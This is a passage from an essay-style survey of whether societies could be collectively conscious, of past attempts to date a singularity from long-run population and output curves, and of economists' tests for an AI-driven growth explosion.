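The most elaborate argument for collective awareness comes from a philosopher who is not sure he believes it. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, addresses materialists, who hold that people have experiences because of the way their matter works together. His argument has five steps:

1. Consciousness depends on how a system's parts work together, whatever their material.
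2. The parts do not have to touch.
3. The parts may have minds of their own.
4. The whole does not have to be clever, since rabbits are conscious.
5. The United States works together in the ways that materialists usually think matter, so it is probably conscious.

The first step is a form of functionalism. The main argument for it is that if aliens talked, joked and made friends as we do, it would seem parochial to call them unconscious because they had no neurons.

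Schwitzgebel defends the next two steps with imaginary aliens. His "supersquids" think with nerve centres spread through a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light. They can detach these tentacles and send them across the sea while still thinking as one animal, and it is hard to see why being separated by water should end their experience. His "antheads" look like woolly mammoths and appreciate Shakespeare, but their heads contain ten million insects, none of which knows who Shakespeare was.

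For the last step he compares the country with a brain. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with roughly 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections. The United States has about 300 million people, each eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, and most of what Americans see is the work of other people. If one three-hundredth of this stimulation counts as communication between people, the total is

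300 million × 100 million ÷ 300 = 100 trillion.

The count is generous because it includes a glance at a painted wall as a message from the painter. But a mouse has fewer than 100 million neurons, so if mice are conscious, a country probably doesn't have too few connections to be conscious. Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity is not enough, since a gigantic download would feel nothing. He adds that the United States pursues goals and monitors itself. Its army goes around mountains, its census counts its members, and its State Department announces its position on foreign affairs.

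Chalmers suggested a reply to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it. A country's abilities may come mostly from those of its people, and only a little from how they interact. If two intelligent creatures ran an anthead by talking to each other inside its hump, we could explain everything it did without supposing that there was a third mind. Schwitzgebel answers that 300 million people exchange vastly more information than two, and that a rabbit's visual system may do most of the processing needed to spot a snake before it alerts the rest of the brain. A whole that relies on capable parts could therefore still be conscious, but its competence is poor evidence that it is, because much of a country's intelligent behaviour is what we would expect from intelligent citizens.

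Andy Clark, a philosopher who studies how minds extend into their surroundings, has argued that consciousness needs very fast, synchronised signals between neurons. No society has anything comparable. Schwitzgebel replies that we would not deny consciousness to planet-sized aliens merely because their thoughts took hours to cross their brains. This reply persuades only people who already share his intuition about aliens.

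Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that a global mind would exist. Schwitzgebel thinks the United States qualifies partly because it does so many things as a unit, and he suggests that humanity as a whole may not. Last's complaint that global institutions barely exist supports this doubt. On this argument, several national minds might therefore exist long before a planetary one.

Schwitzgebel leaves open whether the country is conscious, materialists need a better criterion of consciousness, or nobody should trust a theory of mind that tries to cover every possible creature.

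### A nation that imitates a brain

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block challenged the first step with a thought experiment. As Schwitzgebel describes it, the people of China form a communication network that works like the one in a human brain. Each person might have a telephone and a simple rule, such as "if enough people ring you within a minute, ring everyone on your list". If organisation is all that matters for consciousness, the right pattern of calls should give the nation a toothache, even if nobody in it has one. Block thought this was absurd, and concluded that consciousness also requires something like human biology.

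Block's imaginary nation copies a brain much more closely than any real society does. Anyone who agrees with Block about that nation should reject Schwitzgebel's first step. But someone who thinks the telephone network would feel the toothache can still doubt that the United States feels anything, because its citizens do not interact the way neurons do.

Many people share this sense of absurdity, though perhaps not everywhere. List cites a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz in which participants were much more willing to say that groups have intentions than that they have feelings. Bryce Huebner and colleagues found that this intuition depends partly on culture. Huebner also argues that it is just as hard to imagine how a mass of neurons, blood and bone could be conscious as it is to imagine how a group could be, and we know that such a mass can be conscious.

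Schwitzgebel replies to Block that common sense alone cannot settle which systems are aware. By common sense, the telephone network is not aware, but talking Martians with no neurons would be. Block therefore needs to identify the feature of neurons that matters, and Schwitzgebel thinks the United States also has the features given in the best available answers. A theory from neuroscience provides an answer that would rule out the United States.

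### Why two people talking do not make a third mind

*Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2015) sets out integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another. Phi (Φ) measures how much of this influence would disappear if the system were cut in two at its weakest point.

A simplified version of phi, which List takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, is easy to work out for a pair of lamps that can change once a second. If each lamp's next state depends only on its own present state, separating them loses nothing, and phi is 0. If each lamp instead copies the other, someone who can see only the first lamp can't tell whether it will be on or off next, which is one bit of uncertainty. The second lamp adds another bit, so phi is 2. With two such pairs that aren't connected, phi is still 2 for each pair but 0 for the four lamps together,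 because separating the pairs loses nothing.

Under the exclusion rule, when one system contains another, only the system with the highest phi is conscious. Tononi and Koch illustrate this with five small systems, each with a phi of 0.19, joined by weak links into a larger one with a phi of 0.03. The five small systems have experiences, but the larger one has none. Similarly, two people in conversation form a system with a phi above zero, but it is much lower than the phi of either brain, so only the two individuals are conscious. By this reasoning, the United States is not conscious either.

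Tononi and Koch defend the rule on grounds of parsimony. They think that if a neuron's activity already makes a difference as part of a person's brain, also treating it as part of a national mind would count the same difference twice.

The rule would imply that two people could become one mind if their brains were linked tightly enough. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if these gradually carried less and less, one mind would suddenly become two when the phi of the whole fell below that of each half. The same reasoning should also work in reverse. If surgeons joined two people's brains with more and more fibres, they would remain two people for a long time. Then one small addition would raise the phi of the joined system above that of either brain, and a single mind would replace the original two.

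Turchin's global "superbeing", with its directly connected nervous systems, might therefore be aware only if its members stopped being aware as individuals. Faster internet connections probably would not have this effect. Schwitzgebel counts streamed video as communication between people, but video travels mostly one way, and the theory requires each part to both affect the rest and be affected by it.

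Tononi and Koch also expect digital computers to experience next to nothing, even if they behave exactly as we do. If that is right, the hundreds of billions of AI agents that Evans and colleagues expect could make society much more capable while adding hardly any experience to it.

Schwitzgebel thinks the exclusion rule leads to absurdities of its own. A big enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, might integrate more information than a human brain does. Under the rule, one extra postal vote could then make every voter unconscious, even though they all kept talking as before. Block had made a similar objection to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who stipulated that no creature capable of pain has parts capable of pain. If tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons, Putnam's rule would imply that you were unconscious, even though you behaved exactly as you do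 now.

Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, adds the example of a camera, to which Tononi attributes a trace of consciousness. It would be odd if the camera lost this trace because an engineer built it into the eye of a conscious robot. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) tries to give materialists another way to avoid Schwitzgebel's conclusion by proposing a more careful rule about conscious parts. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the rule is ad hoc and may not even exclude the groups that exist now.

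Oddity is a weak objection from someone who asks us to take a conscious United States seriously. A better reason to doubt the exclusion rule is that little of the evidence for the theory bears on it. Most of that evidence concerns integration within brains. After surgeons separate the two halves of a patient's brain, the patient does seem to have two streams of experience, as the theory predicts. But that could be true even if larger wholes were sometimes conscious along with their parts.

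### Agents that may feel nothing

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit define an agent by what it does: it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A company with a sales forecast, a profit target and a budget can meet all three conditions. The shoppers in a supermarket cannot meet them as a group, because they have no common organisation. List argues that we should accept group agents as real because some of our best theories, such as the economic theory of the firm, rely on them.

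List then separates access to information from experience. A university knows things, attends to some and neglects others. It sleeps when its offices close for the holidays and wakes if the press uncovers a scandal. He calls this "awareness", using the word in a weaker sense than it has in "collective awareness". Vinge's networks could "wake up" in List's sense without feeling anything.

List thinks existing groups have little or no experience, and his argument does not depend on the exclusion rule. He gives three reasons to expect a group's phi to be low. Large organisations divide into departments that depend more on their own members than on one another. Most of the information processing happens inside individual people. And a central body such as a board can keep working if part of it behaves at random. If eight directors are split six to two, a ninth who votes by tossing a coin cannot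 change the majority. List concludes that a typical group's phi would be far lower than that of a rat or a mouse.

List's argument requires only that a high phi is necessary for rich experience, so his conclusion stands even if a high phi is not sufficient for consciousness. This makes the argument easier to defend than the full theory, because Aaronson has described a possible system that would only do mechanical calculation and still have a very high phi.

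Kramer replies that groups could in principle integrate enough information, though their experiences would probably be very unlike ours. List allows for this in science-fiction cases. So List's argument is reasonably strong against the claim that today's companies and states are aware, but much weaker against the claim that a future society could be aware if its members' brains were directly linked.

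In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a formal test for group agency. The test compares a detailed causal model of all the members with a simpler one that treats the group as a single agent. A researcher changes something in the detailed model, such as what the members want, and works out the result. She then makes the corresponding change in the simpler model and works out the result there. If the two results agree for every such change, the simpler model is a faithful summary. The group then counts as an agent if the simpler model shows it acting rationally towards a goal. Since even a stone could count as an agent that is indifferent to everything, Jørgensen and colleagues also define a "non-trivial" agent, whose behaviour must vary with its circumstances.

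Their simplest example is an AI system with two parts, an actor and a critic. Suppose it chooses routes for a delivery van. The critic predicts how good each route will be and tries only to make its predictions accurate. The actor picks the route with the best prediction. Neither part aims at fast deliveries, but if roadworks slow one street, the critic lowers its prediction for routes that use it, and the actor picks a different route. Together they behave like one agent that wants fast deliveries.

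Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries in which 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting rule, their error was 95 per cent smaller than if they had assumed that nothing would change. Under median voting it was 89 per cent smaller, and when a randomly chosen citizen decided, it was 9 per cent larger. The same citizens can therefore form a fairly coherent agent or hardly one at all, depending on the voting rule.

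Since two simple programs can pass the test, passing it is no sign of experience.

### What depends on the answer

Teilhard's version of the collective singularity requires awareness, because he expected the noosphere to become a super-consciousness. Vinge's 1993 prediction also requires it, if "wake up" means that the network would begin to have experiences. Bostrom's collective superintelligence, Heylighen's self-organising web and the mixed society of Evans and colleagues could all develop without feeling anything.

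The main dangers also require only agency, not awareness. Schneider worries that global brains will develop their own goals, and Jørgensen and colleagues worry that harmless AI systems could combine into a harmful one.

Awareness matters most for what people would owe the collective. If a society could suffer, its interests might count alongside those of its members, and someone might argue for sacrificing a few people to spare it pain. List and Pettit hold that a group agent should have only the rights that serve individuals, though it must answer for what it does. An oil company should be responsible for a spill without having all the rights of a person. List's case against group experience supports limiting a group's rights in this way. But Kramer discusses the philosopher Baddorf's argument that only something conscious can be accountable. If Baddorf is right, an unconscious global brain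 could not be held to account, and people would have to take the blame for its actions.

### Evidence from joined brains

Tononi and Koch point out that engineers could, within limits, replace a network that has feedback with a one-way network that gives the same answers. The second network would have a phi of zero, so if their theory is true, no test of behaviour alone can detect consciousness. A government's announcement that the nation is grieving does not show that the nation is conscious either, because an official who knows what grief is could write it whether or not the nation felt anything.

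Experiments on people are more promising. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain of someone who is awake, the cortex responds with a widespread and complicated pattern of activity. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes uniform. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it do not report being less conscious. This is another problem for Russell's argument from the number of neurons.

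Tononi and Koch propose connecting an artificial circuit to a person's brain to see whether experience changes only when the circuit becomes part of the system with the highest phi. An experiment that joined two brains would be more relevant to whether a society could be aware. If two people reported separate experiences until a small increase in the connection produced a single point of view, that would be strong evidence for the exclusion rule. If each person kept a separate experience while a third, shared one appeared, that would be strong evidence against the rule, although it is hard to see how anyone could detect the third experience except through the two people.

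Even if an experiment of this kind succeeded, its results could fit both the view that integration is enough for consciousness and Block's view that biology matters as well. This is because researchers cannot calculate phi exactly for a real brain, let alone a country, and every person they test has neurons. List discusses another theory, which ties consciousness to a "global workspace" that collects information from specialised parts and sends it back to all of them. A well-organised government might have one. Until experiments on brains can distinguish between these theories, whether a society counts as conscious will depend on which theory is used.

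## Dating the singularity from long-run growth curves

Some writers try to date the singularity by plotting population, economic output or important events over thousands of years. They find that growth keeps speeding up, and extend the curve to the point where it becomes infinite. They don't study groups or AI. The best-known date from this method was Friday, 13 November 2026.

### A single player against nature

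Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, start from a simple equation for population growth:

dN/dt = aN

N is the number of people and a is what they call productivity, yearly births minus deaths per person. If a is constant, N grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. The population then levels off, as a population of fruit flies does in a milk bottle.

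Von Foerster and his two co-authors thought that humans might be an exception. Animals that communicate poorly can do little except compete. People can form coalitions, and in the end the whole population might act as "a single person" in a game against nature. A bigger coalition might play better, since it has more people to invent a plough and more to copy it. Productivity would then rise with numbers:

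a = a₀N^(1/k), so dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is close to Heylighen's idea of society as an organism, with population growth as the measure of how well the organism is doing. The solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year, K is a constant and t₀ is the year in which N becomes infinite. In the general growth formula that Sandberg gives, φ is 1 + 1/k, so any positive k produces hyperbolic growth.

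To find the constants, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with an error of 5.5 years either way on the date. The estimates typically missed the curve by about 7 per cent. With k so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 34. By 2016, as Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, works out, the population would have been doubling every five years, and by the end of 2025 every six months.

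The paper argues that the date is robust. Using the equation and the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But this works only for people who lived after population had begun to follow the curve. The economist Javier Birchenall points out that someone in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. His 2026 essay in *Science* is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

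The formula also fails when extended far enough into the past. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Von Foerster and colleagues explained that their assumption about communication must lose its meaning somewhere in the distant past, but they did not consider that this might also happen in the near future.

### A joke that beat the demographers

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, but an error of five and a half years makes the month meaningless. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes a report that von Foerster looked near the centre of the range for a suitable day and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says, "It was a joke." Time (1960) had already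 reported that von Foerster did not really expect infinitely many people and was using the equation to draw attention to the dangers of accelerating growth.

Demographers objected to the paper, and letters to *Science* called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). One letter-writer, Ansley Coale, wrote in 1961 that most demographers took the paper for a joke and that its theory could not withstand scrutiny, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. An obvious flaw, mentioned in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), is that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record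 time.

Von Foerster defended the paper so stubbornly that it is hard to tell how serious he was. The historian Alan MacEachern, who searched von Foerster's archive for an answer, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster wrote a withering reply to one letter, learned at the last minute that the letter was itself a joke, and had to rewrite his reply before it went to print.

Dorn turned out to be wrong. The table compares the formula with rounded population figures.

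| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For three decades the real population was ahead of the doomsday curve. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which is listed in his *Papers on World Population*. The demographers were right that the formula was absurd, but according to Birchenall it predicted population better than their own projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

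The curve and the population crossed in about 1993, halfway between the paper and its doomsday, but the failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The formula requires yearly growth of about 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2.9 per cent in 1993 and 9 per cent in 2016. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell. The total stayed close to the curve for another twenty-five years only because it had started ahead, which shows that a curve can keep fitting the data for decades after the process behind it has stopped.

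The world had about 8.2 billion people on 13 November 2026, according to *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. The report also quotes a United Nations projection that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Cohen argues that the prediction failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

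It is a little unfair to call von Foerster's 1960 "doomsday" equation a failed prediction, because the paper ends by recommending a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha 2026) argues that critics who treat the paper as a failed prediction have missed the joke, and that its real subject was self-regulation.

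He is probably right about what von Foerster meant. But the paper predicted that control would be extraordinarily difficult, and the measures it mentions are laws and heavy taxes on large families. In most countries births fell without such drastic measures. In November 1960 a woman in Nova Scotia made a better forecast in a letter to von Foerster, which MacEachern found in the archive. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon take care of itself. The equation left out this mechanism.

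The error of 5.5 years measures how far the date could move if the formula was correct. It does not include the chance that the formula was wrong. Even a small change to the formula can move the date by decades. The article *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a doomsday in 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17 instead of 0.99.

### One smooth curve or a few jumps

Larger populations may still innovate faster, even though one forecast based on that claim failed. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, gives separate evidence for it. When the ice melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas isolated five regions from one another: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 the largest region had the most advanced technology and the densest population, the others followed roughly in order of size,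 and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This is what one would expect if more people have more ideas, but there are only five cases, and the largest region had other advantages, such as more animals that people could domesticate.

A single hyperbola may not fit the whole of history. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) repeats von Foerster's exercise with current population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Early growth was roughly exponential, doubling about every 2,100 years. It then sped up and became hyperbolic only around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The curve from then on points to a singularity in 2030, very near von Foerster's date. Yakovenko's latest version replaces the infinity with a population peak in 2030, though the United Nations expects growth to continue for another half century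 after that.

If the hyperbola began in 1700, it describes three centuries of industry instead of two thousand years of human cooperation. The original formula has the same problem. It gives 580 million people for 1700, close to the usual estimate of about 600 million, but only 95 million for the year 1, far below modern estimates.

Those modern estimates are also uncertain. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 *Atlas of World Population History* supplied many of the numbers that growth theorists use, put the population at 170 million in the year 1 and 265 million in the year 1000. A United Nations table from 1999 gives 300 million and 310 million. The first pair of figures implies that the population doubled about every 1,600 years, and the second about every 21,000. Anyone studying whether growth was already accelerating before industry has to choose between estimates that differ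 this much.

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady exponential growth, for hunting, farming and industry, rather than a single curve. In the round figures he has used since, output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and about 67 times faster again with industry. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

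Hanson also noticed that each of the earlier modes multiplied output by a few hundred before the next began. That is about eight doublings, which would take 120 years at 15 years each, so a new mode might arrive within this century. He called this only weak evidence, and I agree, because it rests on just two transitions. But his model explains better than the hyperbola why growth in world output has not accelerated since the 1960s. Hanson would expect no acceleration between jumps, whereas growth on a hyperbola keeps accelerating, so its proponents need a special explanation.

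The economist David Roodman revisited the smooth curve with better statistics. Von Foerster's method treats each gap between the data and the curve as a separate error, which implies that the Black Death could kill a third of Europe in 1350 without affecting the figures for 1400. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) instead includes random shocks in the growth process. Growth in each period has an expected part, which can rise with the size of the economy, and a random part, and each period starts from where the previous one ended. Running such a model forward many times produces a spread of possible futures instead of one curve.

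Fitted to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the model almost always reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman, who doesn't believe in infinite output, takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than it looks, and notes that an explosion that uses up natural resources could end in collapse. His model predicted faster growth than the world has had in recent decades. Its range of dates reflects the uncertainty better than von Foerster's 5.5 years, but the model still applies one rule to the whole of history, so it can't be used to estimate how likely it is that the rule has changed.

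Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined that assumption in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He concluded that the figures for early population and output are too unreliable to show a steady acceleration before modern times. Much of the apparent fit comes from the large increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which either a hyperbola or a jump in the growth rate can reproduce.

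Defenders of the smooth curve reply that for most of history, extra food led to more people, so the economy could grow no faster than the population could. When output began to outrun this limit, the surplus raised incomes instead. On this view, the Industrial Revolution looks like a sudden break in living standards, but total output continued along the old curve. The idea is attractive and might be true, but it depends on total output in centuries when nobody measured it, so I give Garfinkel's doubts more weight than any of the dates.

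### Counting milestones

Ray Kurzweil's argument covers technology and evolution as well as population and output. In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", he argues that people use the tools of one stage to build the next, so each stage arrives sooner. When a single technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. Calculating machines went from gears to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and Kurzweil finds that computing power per dollar kept growing throughout.

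He concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure is easy to reproduce. If progress in the first decade runs at twice the old rate, and the rate doubles every decade after that, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

All of this growth is finite, so Kurzweil dated the singularity by choosing a threshold rather than by finding where a formula reaches infinity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. If capacity doubles every year, lowering the threshold to a million would move the date to 2035. His law also depends on more computing bringing a matching amount of progress, which a chart of computing prices cannot establish, however well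 his shorter-range forecasts have done.

Kurzweil's broader evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, in which the gaps between events keep shrinking. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently made a similar list of turning points in the history of life and civilisation. He found that each gap was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Gaps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, as the doubling times in hyperbolic growth do, and Panov's sequence reaches its limit in about 2004.

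Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, reanalysed both lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and Its Big History Implications* (2018). Simple hyperbolas fitted them almost perfectly, with singularities in 2029 for Kurzweil's list and 2027 for Panov's. Both dates are close to von Foerster's, which impressed him. Unlike Kurzweil, he interpreted the singularity date as the point around which acceleration gives way to a long slowdown.

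The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between measurements would be, because the lists may reflect how much their compilers know about each period. Suppose a historian, knowing more about recent times, picks one event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before. If the pattern continues, they shrink to zero on the day she writes the list. Someone using the same method in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500. Panov's limit was 2004, one year before he published his analysis.

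Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, is an especially useful critic because Kurzweil used data that Modis had collected. In 2002 Modis combined thirteen lists of milestones from different sources. To turn dates into a measure of change, he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, which implies that a milestone followed by a gap half as long added twice as much complexity.

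The acceleration depends on treating the milestones as equally important. If the internet matters less than the first multicellular animals, recent events may be close together only because the lists include less important ones. Combining thirteen lists doesn't remove this problem when their authors all share the same view of which recent events are important.

Modis also showed that accepting the data doesn't require accepting a singularity, because an S-shaped curve, which speeds up at first and later levels off, fitted them well too. On that curve, change was fastest around 1990. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of such a curve for endless acceleration. Modis's date for the fastest change is as suspect as the other dates, since it also fell close to the time of writing. But the same milestones can support an explosion, a turning point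 or a slowdown that has already begun, so they aren't good evidence for any one of them.

### Could AI restart the loop?

The population model at least has a mechanism, and it is fairly clear where it broke. More people had more ideas, the ideas produced more food, and the food supported more people. The last step failed when richer families began to have fewer children. Tractors and factories replaced some of the missing labour, but they could not come up with new ideas. Societies could still send a larger share of their people to university, but that share has an upper limit.

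AI might restore the link by giving society a new way to turn wealth into researchers. As the economy grew, people could buy more chips, run more AI researchers on them and use their discoveries to speed up growth further. The nine-month limit would no longer apply, because copying a program takes minutes. The AI wouldn't need to be much cleverer than a human scientist, as long as it was cheap enough to run in large numbers. If von Foerster's coalition could include AI agents, it could start growing again even while the human population shrank.

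This would require much more than the software loop at an AI company. The AI systems would have to do nearly all of the research, including choosing problems and running experiments, because otherwise the number of human scientists would still limit progress. Their discoveries would have to raise output in farming, construction, energy and medicine as well as in computing. And society would have to invest the extra output in more AI research instead of consuming it.

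Even then, growth would keep speeding up only if the number of researchers grew faster than the difficulty of research. This is the same condition as r above 1 in the model of AI research, but applied to the whole economy, and whether the economy could meet it is an open question.

Nobody can infer the date of the singularity from past growth curves, because they reflect how quickly food production increased the number of human inventors. A feedback loop that ran on chips would have its own speed and starting point. So even if hyperbolic growth returned, that would not make 2027, 2045 or 2047 a more likely date.

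## What economists object, and the replies

Economists who doubt that AI could restart this loop usually give one of four reasons: growth statistics show no acceleration, new ideas are getting harder to find, tasks that machines cannot do hold back the rest of the economy, or AI's measured gains are small. All four have serious replies, some of which come from the economists' own models.

### Looking for the signs

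In this debate, "singularity" means an economic event. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) describes it as a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which growth rises rapidly. He uses growth of 20 per cent a year as a working threshold, which would double output in under four years.

Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, notes that the cost of computing fell by about 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. The effect on the whole economy depends on how easily information can replace everything else, because people also need food, houses and energy.

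Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace labour with computing as relative prices change. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, and firms respond by using 1.25 per cent more computing per worker, the elasticity is 1.25. When it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on the input that is getting cheaper. When it is below 1, they use more of that input but spend a shrinking share on it, so the expensive input increasingly determines how fast they can grow.

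Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, machines that improve by 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth speeds up until it goes off his chart after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the rate of innovation stays constant throughout. The acceleration comes from machines making more machines. Workers get only a tiny share of the total, but the total is so large that wages also soar.

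He then listed six signs that should appear before such a singularity and looked for them in American data up to about 2015. The last column of the table gives a more recent rating where there is one.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, so ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970 | Neutral |
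| Owners of capital get a rising share of income | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio had been falling slowly | Not tracked |
| Computers, software and similar assets become a larger share of capital | Yes, but slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
| Industries outside computing show hidden productivity gains | No | Not tracked |

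The sixth test checks the second. Some people in Silicon Valley say productivity is exploding but official statistics miss it. If statisticians were underestimating improvements in computers, the industries that use computers should seem to get more and more output from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this.

Only two of the six tests were positive, both weakly. Nordhaus projected the recent rise in capital's share forward in a straight line, and it reached 80 per cent in about 2100, give or take twenty years. In his simulation, that is roughly when growth passes 20 per cent a year. Information capital would take more than a century to become as dominant.

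A straight line is poorly suited to dating an acceleration, though. If AI began to replace workers quickly, capital's share would rise faster than the line predicts, and the forecast would be decades too late. A participant in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that Nordhaus uses fairly little short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. Nordhaus's model describes a slow build-up across the whole economy. An intelligence explosion inside an AI company would not affect any of his six measures until its products were in wide use. His results are therefore strong evidence that no economic singularity had begun by 2015, but much weaker evidence about whether one could begin in the 2030s.

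### What the 2025 and 2026 figures add

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates and extends these tests every month. In July 2026 the lab rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence". The neutral indicators included output growth, labour productivity and total factor productivity (the growth that extra workers and machines do not explain).

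The ratings compare each indicator with the range it would probably have stayed in if it had fluctuated around its 2010 level. A result in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth as strong. Six of the 12 indicators are in the top fifth, well above the two or three expected by chance. But an indicator that was rising long before modern AI and kept rising would also score well. The lab describes both of its strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' assets, as continuing such a rise.

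The lab now rates real interest rates as a mild indicator, up from neutral in an earlier edition. These rates depend on what people expect. If investors thought they would soon be much richer, they would have less reason to save and would demand higher interest. But rates could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as heavier government borrowing.

The lab dropped Nordhaus's fourth test because its economists are not sure which way the ratio of capital to output should move. If machines could run the economy without workers, each machine might produce so much more that capital would fall relative to output. A negative result on that test may therefore be weaker evidence against a singularity than Nordhaus thought.

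Economists disagreed over the early figures for 2025. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gave an estimate, made before the official figures, that American productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent that year, slightly below its long-run average. Fortune (2026) reported that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, had concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth, because output in the information and communication industries had risen while employment there fell. Both could be right, since productivity can grow quickly in one sector while the national average hardly changes.

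Spending on AI makes the growth figures harder to interpret. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. But Ovide (2026), in *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth*, describes a dispute over whether AI spending produced half or more of the year's growth or hardly any. The answer depends on imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate output. A company that buys $100 million of chips from Taiwan adds that amount to both American investment and imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to American output.

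Even if growth did come from building data centres, it would not pass Nordhaus's second test. Building a railway raises a country's output whether or not the trains later prove useful. Nordhaus was looking for higher output per hour in the businesses that use AI, and the Stanford figures do not yet show a break from trend there.

### When each discovery takes more researchers

The second objection is that growth depends on research productivity, which has been falling. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that in many industries, products and firms, research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply.

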